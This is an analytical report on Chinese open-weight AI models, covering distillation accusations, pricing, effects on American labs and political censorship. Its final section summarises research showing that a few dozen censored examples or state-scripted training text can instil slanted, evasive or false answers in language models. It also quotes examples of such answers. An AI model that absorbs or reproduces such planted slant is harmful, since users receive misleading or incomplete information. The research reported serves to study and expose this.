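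On July 22, six days after the release of Kimi K3, the president's science and technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote in a post, "We have information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable" (SiliconANGLE, *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI*, 2026). It remained unclear what that information was. Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot had built an internal platform for large-scale distillation and acquired restricted Nvidia servers in Thailand, according to Quartz (2026). Chan and O'Brien reported that the administration called the methods covert but not necessarily illegal. The administration also avoided condemning distillation in general. Kratsios said that legitimate distillation "plays a vital role" in open innovation, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

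China's Ministry of Commerce replied on July 27 that the accusations "lack any actual evidence" and pointed to the very short interval between the American and Chinese releases (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). This defense is weak because distillation usually comes late in a model's training and, if Anthropic's account of MiniMax is right, a laboratory can begin using a new model within a day.

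The ministry's charge of a double standard has more merit. It said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, and at least one has clearly done something similar. According to Fortune, the American startup Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model. But Moonshot had published K2.5's weights for others to use, whereas Anthropic bars Chinese companies from using Claude at all.

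A Chinese model can't have got most of its general knowledge of language, science and code from distillation. If each of MiniMax's 13 million exchanges yielded 2,000 usable tokens, the total would be 26 billion tokens. Alibaba trained Qwen3-Max on 36 trillion, about 1,400 times as many. Even if the exchanges were ten times as long, they would amount to less than 1% of a training set that size.

But a small set of good examples can matter a lot at the end of training. DeepSeek used only about 800,000 examples to train its smaller models on R1's answers, according to its R1 paper. DeepSeek's alleged 150,000 exchanges with Claude are fewer than that, but not a trivial number. The totals alleged for Moonshot and MiniMax are several times larger than 800,000.

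*America's Open-Model Paradox*, from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, takes a similar view. Chinese laboratories have excellent researchers and strong base models of their own, and distillation shortens the expensive process of bringing those models near the frontier. Distillation would then explain more of China's lead over American open-weight developers, who have no lawful way to train on the best closed American models.

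Evidence is mixed on how much Chinese models depend on distillation, which here means training on the answers of American models. Kimi K3 ranked above Claude Fable 5 on a coding leaderboard run by Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, told The Information that K3 challenged the idea that Chinese models advance simply by learning from American ones. A model that only imitated Fable should not beat it, though a developer could start from Fable's answers and improve on them with reinforcement learning. However, Z.ai missed its November target for GLM-5.5, though it released GLM-5.4 that month, and one person familiar with the matter told The Business Times that better American safeguards against distillation were partly responsible for the miss. If that source is right, Z.ai relied on distillation for at least some of its progress.

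Those safeguards may get stronger. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now work together through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, to prevent unauthorized distillation, according to a critical essay from Fudan University. If they succeed, new Chinese models would be slower and more expensive to develop, though the cost of running existing ones would not rise.

### Why do developers give the weights away?

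Low costs explain the low prices, but Chinese companies also let people download their models for free, partly because many foreign customers won't send their data to a Chinese server. Alibaba earned no money from Airbnb by releasing Qwen's weights, but it gained a well-known user it might not otherwise have had.

Open weights also let a developer reach more people than its own chips can serve, because other companies can host the model on theirs. Moonshot is short of chips because of American export controls, and demand for K3 on its own service nearly exhausted its capacity in July.

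Outside developers then do some of the work of adapting the models. By the end of 2025 they had uploaded more than 100,000 derivatives of Qwen to Hugging Face, and the site's most downloaded model late that year was a video-captioning model that ByteDance, the parent company of TikTok, had built on Qwen. Meinhardt and colleagues found that researchers at Chinese laboratories also said they wanted credibility in the global AI community. Fame helps laboratories hire and raise money too. MiniMax, known for its open models, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and its share price doubled on the first day.

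Competition at home may be the strongest reason. More than a dozen Chinese organizations release powerful open models, and Chinese customers are less willing than others to pay for software. A startup with a slightly better closed model would struggle to charge for it while its rivals gave theirs away. The search company Baidu resisted opening its models for years, and its chief executive was one of China's most prominent advocates of closed models, but in June 2025 it released the weights of Ernie 4.5.

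*Zhipu, DeepSeek push China's trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown* (Chang, 2026) reported in June that larger models had not ended the price war. Popularity inside China doesn't make up for low prices, because users who pay little still take up computing power. Foreign customers are more attractive, since a company used to paying $50 per million tokens may consider Kimi K3 a bargain at $15, which is far more than DeepSeek charges. Chan and O'Brien write that intense competition at home is driving companies to expand abroad, as it has in many other Chinese industries.

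It is less clear how the companies will profit from any of this. Alibaba can hope that users of its free Qwen models will rent its cloud servers. DeepSeek has no cloud business, but it has reportedly installed models on site at Chinese public agencies. At least 72 local government bodies were using adapted versions of its models by March 2025.

The Chinese government also favors open models because they spread AI through the economy without license fees, reduce dependence on American software, and support Beijing's claim to be sharing technology with poorer countries. It endorsed open-source AI in a 2017 national plan and made widespread adoption the central aim of AI policy in its AI+ Initiative of August 2025. The State Council has also called for an open-source ecosystem with "international influence". But Baidu kept its leading models closed for eight years after the 2017 plan and changed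 course within months of DeepSeek's success, which suggests that competition had more effect than government policy.

### Could openness give China a lasting advantage?

Luong argues that it could, through two feedback loops.

The first loop is digital. Chinese developers publish good models at low prices, and people around the world download and adapt them. The developers and their Chinese rivals learn from the adaptations and build better models, which attract more users.

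The second loop runs through factories, warehouses and robots. Cheap open models, especially small ones, let Chinese manufacturers use AI in their operations. This produces data that nobody can collect from the internet, such as images of faulty parts. Companies use the data to improve their models, which can then do harder work and produce more data. Little of this needs the most advanced chips, so Luong concludes that American export controls address only part of the problem.

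There is some good evidence for the first loop. Chinese laboratories do build on one another's work, as ByteDance did with Qwen. But anyone can use a published derivative, including American companies, and Anysphere and Harvey have both built commercial products on Kimi. Alibaba also learns nothing from Airbnb's use of Qwen unless Airbnb chooses to share that information, whereas OpenAI can see how people use ChatGPT. American companies get more of this kind of feedback. Luong cites a RAND Corporation estimate that American models received 93% of worldwide visits to chatbot sites in August 2025.

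The evidence for the second loop is thinner. Luong's main example is a factory in Guangdong where AI inspection with 5G cameras cut equipment repair rates by 20% and saved more than a million yuan, about $140,000, a year. For the loop to work, the images would have to reach a model developer and improve a model that other factories use, and the example doesn't show either step. A camera system that learns to spot defects in one product may not help with another. Chinese law also limits the sharing of personal data, and Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, wrote in 2025 that the country's high-quality data were "fragmented and scattered".

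Another problem with the argument is that developers often make a good small model by distilling a large one, and training the large one takes a great deal of computing power. A shortage of advanced chips could therefore slow the second loop too, after some delay.

Luong's theory would gain support if Chinese industrial models began to outperform American ones on tasks such as quality inspection, and if their advantage grew as more factories used them. American customers would contribute little to that advantage. Airbnb's use of Qwen, for example, contributes at most to the first loop.

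### Can the low prices last?

Z.ai's accounts suggest that it will have to change how it operates. In 2025 its revenue rose 132% to 724 million yuan ($107 million), and its net loss rose 60% to 4.7 billion yuan, according to Chan and O'Brien. It lost about 6.5 yuan for every yuan of revenue, and the growth rates imply that it lost about 9.4 the year before. Moonshot is in a better position to put off such changes. It raised $2 billion in May 2026 at a valuation of over $20 billion, roughly 100 times its annual recurring revenue of more than $200 million.

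Chinese developers can raise revenue by giving less away. Alibaba kept Qwen4-Max closed, and some new licenses require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. If those terms cover hosting providers, they could weaken the competition that keeps prices near running costs. A developer that collects a fee from every large host can recover some of its research spending, and customers will pay for it through higher prices.

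The Chinese government could also limit supply. Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to the country's most advanced models, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security. Meinhardt and colleagues warned in 2025 that official support for open models might not last, especially if a serious incident made misuse a bigger concern. Even after a ban, Americans could keep running models they had already downloaded, such as GLM-5.2, at the same low cost for years, but those models would fall further behind each new generation.

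Shortages of computing power are a more immediate threat. A new American rule on access to overseas data centers took effect in November. People familiar with the matter have since told The Business Times that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that access entirely. Z.ai had hoped to release GLM-5.5 by the end of the year, but it could slip into early 2027 or later for the same reason. Slower releases would give customers who want the newest abilities more reason to pay American prices, though they would not make today's models more expensive.

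So existing open models should stay cheap, but it is less certain that their successors will be. Models near the Chinese frontier already cost much more than DeepSeek's, though prices there can also fall. Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October, costs $10 per million output tokens, a third less than K3 did in July.

### Dumping or start-up losses?

The House committees compare Chinese models to Huawei's network equipment and DJI's drones, which spread through the United States at prices American competitors could not match. This is close to an accusation of dumping, which in trade law generally means selling a product abroad for less than it sells for at home or costs to make. Predatory pricing is a more sinister version, in which a company accepts losses to drive out its rivals and then raises its prices.

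A startup may sell each token at a profit and still lose billions on research, in the hope that revenue will eventually grow enough to pay for it. Heavy losses therefore don't show that a company is selling below cost. The first test is whether the price covers the cost of running the model.

A rough estimate suggests that Moonshot's price for Kimi K2.5 covers the cost of running it. The model uses 32 billion weights per token, so a million tokens take about 64 quadrillion operations. A rented B300 that sustained 300 trillion operations a second, well below its advertised speed, would need about 213 seconds, at a cost of 43 cents. Moonshot charged an average of $1.20 per million tokens. Long documents or half-empty servers could raise the cost considerably, so the estimate is less reliable than Moonshot's accounts would be. Independent hosts offer a better check. If American providers with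 no Chinese subsidies can profitably sell the same model at the same price, that price is not below the running cost.

Prices and the terms of state funding would help to separate the two explanations. Lower prices for Americans than for Chinese customers would point to dumping, but the price war in China makes such a gap unlikely. A public fund that invests alongside Alibaba and Tencent and expects a return acts much like any other investor, whereas one that covers a company's losses on condition that it wins foreign customers is paying for market share. The committees quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who describe combining cheap technology exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding", which shows that some people in the Chinese system hope foreign customers will become dependent on Chinese technology. A funding agreement that required a company to win foreign customers would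 be much stronger evidence.

Predatory pricing also requires a way to recover the losses later, and open weights make that difficult. If Moonshot doubled its prices after an American rival closed, customers could move to a host running an older Kimi, or to GLM or DeepSeek. A general price increase would require closed successors, restrictive licenses, or an agreement among companies that are now undercutting one another. For now, the losses at Z.ai and Moonshot look more like those of startups in a crowded market, where state support helps some of them keep going.

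## What do cheap open models do to American AI companies?

Competition among hosting providers keeps the price of an open-weight model close to the cost of running it. American companies that sell closed models can't easily undercut that price for tasks the open model does well enough. They can still charge a premium for harder tasks. The damage therefore depends on how much of their revenue comes from easier tasks and how readily customers switch.

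### How an open model limits a closed model's price

*The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) studied prices on OpenRouter between May and September 2025. Sixteen providers competed to sell access to DeepSeek-V3, while Amazon's and Google's clouds sold Claude Sonnet 4 at exactly Anthropic's price, which suggests that Anthropic set their price. Weighted by use, closed models cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens and open models cost $0.23.

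A closed lab can charge more than the price of an open model if its own model is better, because its customers spend less on fixing failures. Suppose a task takes 50,000 tokens and an open model costs $1 per million tokens, or 5 cents per task. If the open model fails on one more task in every hundred than the closed model, and each failure takes $5 worth of a person's time to fix, the extra failures cost an average of 5 cents per task. The closed model is then worth up to 10 cents per task to the customer, or $2 per million tokens. If each failure costs $50 to fix, the extra failures cost 50 cents per task, and the closed model is worth up to 55 cents per task, or $11 per million tokens.

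Some customers are clearly in the $50 group. Jon Gordner's startup, Comment.io, is building a document editor for programmers and AI agents, and it has stayed with American models. In NPR's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models*, he explains that a cheaper model would save a few dollars, but the company could then spend two or three weeks fixing mistakes.

Labs can't easily charge one customer $2 and another $11 for the same model, so they sell small, cheap models alongside expensive flagships. *The Price of Progress* (2025) compared what models cost to run with their error rates on a test of difficult science questions. Open models offered the best value at low and medium prices, while closed models mostly did at high prices. If open models are putting competitive pressure on American labs, the labs should therefore cut the prices of their small models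 first and most.

Comparisons of token prices can mislead, because some models use more tokens than others to finish the same job. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) instead measured the cost of a complete run on a test where agents write rules for detecting cyberattacks. Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash scored 0.74 for $2 a run, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 0.69 for $50. GLM's lead depended on allowing longer runs, since the leading open and closed models scored too close together to rank under the test's usual limit of 70 messages. In either case, a customer with this kind of task has little reason to pay 25 times as much.

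### How much can a company save by routing?

Many companies use both open and closed models through routing, sending easy tasks to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model. Suppose a firm spends $100,000 a month on a closed model and moves the tasks behind 70% of that spending to an open model that is 90% cheaper. The remaining tasks still cost $30,000, and the moved tasks cost $7,000 instead of $70,000, so the monthly bill falls to $37,000.

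In general, if a share *s* of spending moves to a model that is cheaper by a fraction *d*, the new bill is the old one multiplied by (1 − *s* × *d*). Justin Summerville of OpenRouter puts *d* between 60% and 90% for open Chinese models compared with the top American ones, according to Quartz. That range gives the following monthly bills:

| Share of spending moved | Open model 60% cheaper | 75% cheaper | 90% cheaper |
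|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | $82,000 | $77,500 | $73,000 |
| 50% | $70,000 | $62,500 | $55,000 |
| 70% | $58,000 | $47,500 | $37,000 |
| 95% | $43,000 | $28,750 | $14,500 |

The closed lab's loss depends only on the share of its spending that the firm moves to an open model. If the firm moves 70% of its $100,000 monthly spending, the lab loses $70,000 a month. The open model's discount determines how the firm and the hosting provider divide that money. With a 90% discount, the firm keeps $63,000 and the host gets $7,000, a tenth of what the lab loses.

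Once the open model is cheap, further discounts save the firm little. If the model became free, the firm's bill would fall by $7,000, from $37,000 to $30,000, because it would still pay for its hard tasks. The firm would save $9,000 if it instead moved another 10% of its original spending to the open model at the current price.

The last row may resemble the future an AI investor described in Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*, where open models handle 95% of companies' queries and OpenAI or Anthropic may get the rest. That 95% of queries can account for much less than 95% of spending. If each of the remaining, harder queries costs 20 times as much as an easy one, the labs would keep about half their revenue from a company after losing 95% of its queries.

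### Why didn't customers switch sooner?

Customers moved to open models in 2025 much more slowly than price and test scores alone would justify. Nagle and Yue found that open models scored about 90% as well as closed ones on graduate-level science questions and cost 87% less. Yet open models accounted for only about a fifth of OpenRouter's tokens and about 4% of the revenue. Alibaba's Qwen3 235B scored 75% on the science test, compared with 67% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and cost less than a tenth as much, but GPT-4.1 got orders of magnitude more use.

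Nagle and Yue estimated that, after adjusting for price and benchmark scores, open models were used 63% to 88% less than closed ones. They also calculated that if customers had replaced every closed model that an open one beat on both price and benchmark scores, the average price would have fallen by about 70%. Across the whole market, this would have saved about $25 billion in 2025, but that figure is rough because it is extrapolated from OpenRouter, which handled only around 1% of the market.

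Nagle and Yue could not separate the possible reasons, which include switching costs, trust in familiar brands and reluctance to use foreign models. Benchmarks may also fail to measure qualities that customers pay for, such as reliability over long tasks. If so, some of the $25 billion could not have been saved.

DoorDash's estimates suggest that switching costs are low for a simple API call and higher for a model built into a product. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an analysis for investors, makes the same argument about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Companies have built it into their compliance procedures and the systems that test and release their software, so a rival's better benchmark score won't make them switch. PitchBook estimates that a benchmark lead has a half-life of six to twelve months and expects switching costs to last longer.

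Companies with larger bills also recover the cost of switching sooner, because much of the work costs the same however heavily a company uses the model. If engineers need $30,000 worth of time to move a product to a model that is 90% cheaper, a company spending $2,000 a month on the old model needs almost 17 months to save that much, and by then it may want a newer model. A company spending $200,000 a month saves that much in five days.

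By 2026 more companies had bills of that size. Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, said on a podcast that the company had used up its annual AI budget in one quarter, NPR reported. High AI bills also led Lindy to switch to DeepSeek. Tunguz reports in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* that open models now handle more than two-thirds of OpenRouter's tokens. The habits Nagle and Yue observed have therefore weakened there, although large enterprises have been slower to change.

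### Did Chinese models force American prices down?

There was little sign of a general price war among American AI companies after DeepSeek's surge in January 2025. Nagle and Yue found that prices within each family of models stayed fairly steady from May to September. There were exceptions, such as OpenAI's 80% cut to the price of its o3 model in June, but that came five months after the surge. Their data begin too late to show any cuts in the first weeks after the surge.

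Labs may have seen little to gain from cutting prices. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, found that models priced 10% lower had only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. A lab that cut its price by 10% and gained 0.6% more use would lose about 9.5% of its revenue. But the study compared different models, and expensive models are usually better, so it probably understates how much use a lab would gain by cutting the price of a given model.

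The summer of 2026 was different. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Over the next five weeks, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all cut prices or dropped planned increases. The table draws on Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, and Huxiu's *Kimi涨价、OpenAI降价* (2026), with prices per million input and output tokens:

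| Date | Model | Previous or planned price | New price |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 30 | OpenAI GPT-5.6 Luna (small) | $1 / $6 | $0.20 / $1.20 |
| July 30 | OpenAI GPT-5.6 Terra (mid-range) | $2.50 / $15 | $2 / $12 |
| August 10 | Anthropic Claude Sonnet 5 (mid-range) | Planned rise to $3 / $15 | Stays at $2 / $10 |
| August 13 | Google Gemini 3.7 Flash (small) | $1.50 / $7.50 for the previous version | $0.75 / $3.75 until January 2027 |
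| August 21 | OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol (flagship) | $5 / $30 | $4 / $20 for three months |

OpenAI's price cuts fit the pattern that competition from open models should produce. It cut the price of its small model by 80% and its mid-range model by 20%, which put Terra below Kimi K3 in price. The flagship's price did not change at first. OpenAI raised the price of a faster version of the flagship, according to IT之家's *中美AI大模型竞争加剧* (2026).

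The companies gave other reasons. OpenAI said that it had made its models more efficient to run, and Anthropic said that it wanted businesses building on Sonnet 5 to have predictable costs. Greater efficiency would let OpenAI afford the cut, but it doesn't explain why the company passed the saving on to customers. Woolf found a likely reason in OpenAI's chart of quality against cost per task, on which Luna at its old price would have lost to DeepSeek V4 Pro. Luna is therefore the clearest case of a Chinese model forcing down an American price. *China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices* (Liu, 2026) attributes the Terra cut and Anthropic's decision to Chinese competition too, but American labs were also competing with one another.

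Kimi K3 can't be the only reason companies have moved to cheaper AI models. On June 15, a month before its release, Caixin's *AI巨头出现“降价潮” AI应用或向更低成本模式转变* (2026) described a wave of price cuts. Companies were already unhappy about rising AI costs and turning to cheaper models, only some of which were Chinese. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) had reported similar complaints at the start of June. Chinese models gave these customers an alternative, but the size of their bills was a separate problem.

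Chinese prices were meanwhile rising. Kimi K3's output tokens cost more than 3.5 times as much as its predecessor's, and DeepSeek warned customers of a large increase, according to Huxiu. By October, Kimi K3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol cost the same, so customers could no longer save on token prices by choosing the Chinese model. Sol's output price had fallen by two-thirds since June, though in that time OpenAI had placed a more capable model, Astra, above it in its lineup.

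### What happened to Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue?

In Menlo Ventures' survey of American enterprises, closed models handled 81% of tokens and Chinese models about 17%. If all the Chinese tokens had gone to closed models at their average price, closed labs would have earned about 21% more from these companies. That is a rough upper limit on what the labs have lost to Chinese models. The true loss is almost certainly smaller, because some of the work would not have been worth doing at five times the price, and some would have gone to cheap closed models like Luna.

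Nagle and Yue made a similar calculation for OpenRouter in 2025. They estimated that if open models had vanished and every user had moved to the cheapest closed model that was at least as good, total spending would have risen by only 1.0% to 3.5%. The rise was small partly because open models then had a small share and partly because many of their users had a cheap closed alternative, such as Google's small Gemini models.

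Both calculations hold closed models' prices fixed, so they leave out the revenue that labs give up by charging less. Anthropic has published figures showing that price reductions on new models and contractual discounts reduced its revenue growth between the second and third quarters of 2026 by about $600 million, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Its revenue still rose from $11.6 billion to $17 billion, about twelve times its level a year earlier.

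Quarterly growth slowed from about 144% to 47%. Without the $600 million in reductions and discounts, growth would have been about 52%. Even if Chinese models prompted all of those cuts, which is unlikely, the cuts would explain only about 5 of the 97 percentage points by which growth fell.

Customers who left or bought less could explain more of the slowdown, but Anthropic had other problems that quarter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, points to users' dislike of several recent Claude models, problems with Fable's retention of customer data, competition from OpenAI's impressive Astra and possibly a seasonal dip. The June export controls may also have had a lasting effect, because some customers who tried GLM-5.2 while Fable and Mythos were offline may have kept using it. If so, American policy and a Chinese model both contributed to the lost sales.

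Anthropic also went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million. It attributed the loss mainly to buying computing capacity at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under long contracts. It also cited $2 billion in charges for matching employees' donations. Since Anthropic needed extra capacity quickly, it probably was not short of customers.

When Anthropic went public in November, investors did not seem to think that cheap models were about to destroy its business. The company raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering ever (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*), and by December 4 its shares were trading 45% above the offer price. Buyers knew of the risk, because the prospectus had warned that distillation could help competitors launch cheaper products (Zhou, 2026, *The China Clause*).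 Investors could still be wrong about how much cheap models threaten the company.

OpenAI's position looks worse. Its revenue grew by about 50% between the second and third quarters and then stopped growing. At the end of November, its annualized revenue was roughly $50 billion, about the same as two months earlier and some 20% below its internal target (Forlini 2026, *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*). These figures come from anonymous sources, and OpenAI declined to explain how it calculates annualized revenue.

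The reports attribute OpenAI's flat revenue partly to the poor reception of GPT-6.2. But revenue was already flat in October, and OpenAI didn't release the model until November 17, so its reception can only have contributed since then. It may have done so, since Huxiu's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 had only 5.9% of API spending, compared with 23.9% for GPT-6 at the same stage after release.

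Forlini names Anthropic, Google and Amazon as rivals, but no Chinese company. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was 1.7 times OpenAI's, and Google's new Neon model was gaining share on OpenRouter. Chinese competition could still have contributed if it led to OpenAI's price cuts, which meant OpenAI had to sell more tokens to earn the same amount. This explanation is less convincing for ChatGPT, which had just passed 100 million paying users, because a subscriber who wants a finished app is unlikely to replace it with downloaded model weights.

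### Who gains?

Companies that build products on top of models benefit most directly. Anysphere's Composer 2, the Cursor model built on Kimi, cost about a tenth as much as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, according to a Business Insider report cited by Quartz. Having a substitute may also help these companies bargain with model suppliers. OpenAI recently reversed a decision to stop supplying its models to Cursor, Huxiu reported. OpenAI's stalled revenue was one reason to keep the customer, and Cursor's ability to get by with a Chinese base model may have been another.

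Cloud companies can earn money whichever model customers choose. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all sell access to Chinese models on their own servers, and Amazon and Google also sell Claude. If a customer moves from Claude to Kimi within Amazon's cloud, Anthropic loses the sale but Amazon keeps the customer, who probably pays less. Smaller hosting firms depend more on open models. Featherless, a San Francisco company, offers about 30,000 models, and its chief executive compared the choice between frontier and Chinese models to one between a Ferrari and a Honda.

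Chip sellers gain if cheaper tokens raise usage enough to increase demand for chips. During DeepSeek's surge, investors feared that demand would fall, but Nvidia has since become one of the strongest defenders of open models. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, led an open letter in July 2026 urging Washington not to restrict them. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported that Anthropic was the only frontier lab that declined to sign.

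Anthropic has more to lose than most of the signers because it sells its own closed models and has no cloud business that could sell other companies' models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, still agreed with much of the letter. In a statement published by Anthropic, he wrote that open weights strengthen competition "at least for some use cases" and give customers greater control.

American developers of open models may be in a harder position than the closed labs. OpenAI can focus on difficult tasks where Chinese models aren't good enough, but a startup that gives away a mid-range model competes directly with Kimi and GLM, and it can't undercut their license fees, which are usually zero.

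Interconnects, a newsletter about AI research, expects the markets for both closed and open models to grow. It predicts that the leading closed labs will form an oligopoly like today's cloud market, with OpenAI and Anthropic each worth $2 trillion to $10 trillion in five to ten years. Open models would produce more value in total, but many companies would share it. The 2026 figures fit this forecast fairly well, since closed labs still collect most of the money and the savings from open models are spread among thousands of customers.

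### American and European open models

Ara Kharazian, the lead economist at Ramp, told NPR that American companies would respond to Chinese models either by keeping their prices down or by releasing good open models of their own. They have done both, but their open models have had less success so far.

OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025. Nagle and Yue found that its larger version, with about 120 billion weights, was one of a handful of open models that beat popular closed models of the time on both price and performance. The others included models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai.

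Nvidia has been expanding its Nemotron family of models. It can afford to give them away if companies then buy more chips to run them. Thinking Machines, a startup founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, has no chip business to rely on. It released its first model, Inkling, in the same week as Kimi K3 and designed it for customers who want to customize a model heavily. That may be a sensible way to avoid competing on token prices alone.

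Open models from OpenAI, Nvidia, Thinking Machines and the French company Mistral had won little business by September 2026. In Menlo's survey, all developers other than Meta and the Chinese companies, including these four, received only about 4% of open-weight spending. Spending is a crude measure of quality, but the buyers were free to choose these models and seldom did.

Two larger releases came after the survey. In late October, Mistral published the weights of Large 4, a trillion-parameter model, The Next Web reported. It has little more than a third as many parameters as Kimi K3.1 Pro, so a hosting provider can fit it on fewer machines. That can make it cheaper to serve, but it doesn't mean its answers are as good.

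Amazon released Ergo on December 1 and presented it as an American alternative to Chinese models. On Amazon's own coding test, Ergo passed 65% of tasks and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85%, but Ergo cost a tenth as much, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). A company that could detect Ergo's failures automatically could try Ergo first and send only the failures to Opus. If Opus costs $1 per task, Ergo costs 10 cents, and sending Opus the 35% of tasks that Ergo fails adds 35 cents on average. The company would pay 45 cents per task and solve at least as many tasks as with Opus alone.

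The same method works with a Chinese model instead of Ergo, and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher than Ergo on two coding tests. Ergo's best chance may be with companies that worry about a model's origin. Airbnb has faced a congressional inquiry over its use of Qwen, and a company in that position might accept a somewhat weaker model to avoid another inquiry.

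## Do Chinese models give American users Beijing's answers?

Chinese models sometimes give American users the Chinese government's version of events, mostly on a fairly narrow set of subjects such as Taiwan, the Tiananmen Square massacre, Xinjiang and the Communist Party's leaders. Test results vary widely on how often this happens. In one test, only 1 of DeepSeek R1's 1,200 answers in English contained Chinese propaganda, while in another, R1 censored its answers to nearly every question. Both results are believable because the two tests covered very different topics.

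### What does Chinese law require?

In the summer of 2023, China issued its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) sets out the main requirements. Article 4 requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Article 17 requires any service that could sway public opinion or mobilize people to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the internet regulator before public release. In 2024, 238 services completed this process.

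The regulator also audits how models answer politically sensitive questions. After a campaign from April to July 2025, it announced that the developer BaiChuan had stopped using questionable sources of training data and that two other companies had improved their systems for blocking sensitive content.

Pan and Xu tested whether models behave as these rules would suggest. They asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When the questions were in Chinese, BaiChuan's model refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek's 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%, and ChatGLM, an early model from the company now called Z.ai, 10%. The American models refused at most 3%. The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics, so weaker technology can't be the main explanation. The ChatGLM version dated from before the rules took effect, which may be why it refused least of the Chinese models, though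 its academic origins could also explain this.

### How slant gets into a model

The simplest way to censor a model is with a filter, a separate program that checks what goes into or comes out of the model. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) used DeepSeek's API to ask R1, in Chinese, to comment on 646 topics from an archive of articles that Chinese authorities had suppressed. The API rejected four topics with the error message "Content Exists Risk" and returned blank replies to eight more. A filter like this is not part of the weights that users download.

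Training can also put similar behavior into a model's weights. R1 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari et al., 2025) found that on sensitive questions about China, R1 often skips the reasoning and gives a stock statement or a refusal, even when someone runs it privately. V3, R1's base model, censored only 13% of a set of prompts that R1 had censored. R1's further training therefore probably added much of the censorship, although the comparison exaggerates the difference because the researchers chose prompts that R1 censored.

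A little training can produce this effect. Naseh and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on 1,000 ordinary examples and 30 of R1's censored answers about Taiwan. The trained model censored its answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, while its scores in mathematics and science barely fell. It also censored answers on other sensitive subjects that the 30 examples had not covered. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) reports a pattern of internal activity in R1 and Qwen3 that it links to alignment with the Chinese government, which is further reason to think that some of the slant is in the weights.

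A model can also pick up slant from the text it is first trained on, without any decision by its developer. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected Chinese newspaper articles that the government had scripted and articles from an official app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought. They searched CulturaX, a public collection of training text, for documents that shared long passages with these articles. They found 3.1 million, which is 1.64% of the Chinese-language part and about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer that excluded those sites would still keep most of the material.

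Waight and colleagues trained Llama 2, an American model, on more of such text to see whether it would change the model's answers. After 6,400 scripted articles, Llama's answers in Chinese were more favorable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The original model answered that China was an autocracy, while the retrained one answered that it was not and cited China's "people's democracy".

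### Refusals, omissions, framing and false statements

Slanted answers take several forms, and a test that looks for only one of them will miss the rest. These are real examples:

| Form | Question | Answer | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | "Discuss the historical significance of Tiananmen Square." | "I am sorry, I cannot answer that question." | Naseh and colleagues |
| Omission | A question about the Chinese government's internet censorship | The government "manages the Internet in accordance with the law", with no mention of the Great Firewall, which blocks foreign sites | Pan and Xu |
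| Favorable framing | "What is the historical context behind Taiwan's independence movement?" | Taiwan "has always been an inalienable part of China's sacred territory" | Naseh and colleagues |
| False statement | A question about Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize | Liu "is a Japanese scientist known for his contributions to nuclear weapons technology" | Pan and Xu |

The answer about Liu Xiaobo may be an ordinary mistake, since Beijing gains little from it. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a more worrying falsehood. Researchers asked one of DeepSeek's open models about detention camps for Uyghurs and got the answer that there was no evidence the camps existed.

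Users who get a refusal know that something is missing and can look elsewhere, but they may not notice when a fluent answer leaves out the important part. In the *R1dacted* collection, less than 3% of R1's censored answers were refusals, and nearly all the rest were stock statements favorable to China. Qiu and colleagues found a kind of omission that is harder to notice. On 72 topics, about 11% of those that got a reply, R1 mentioned the topic in its reasoning but used none of the topic's key words in its final answer.

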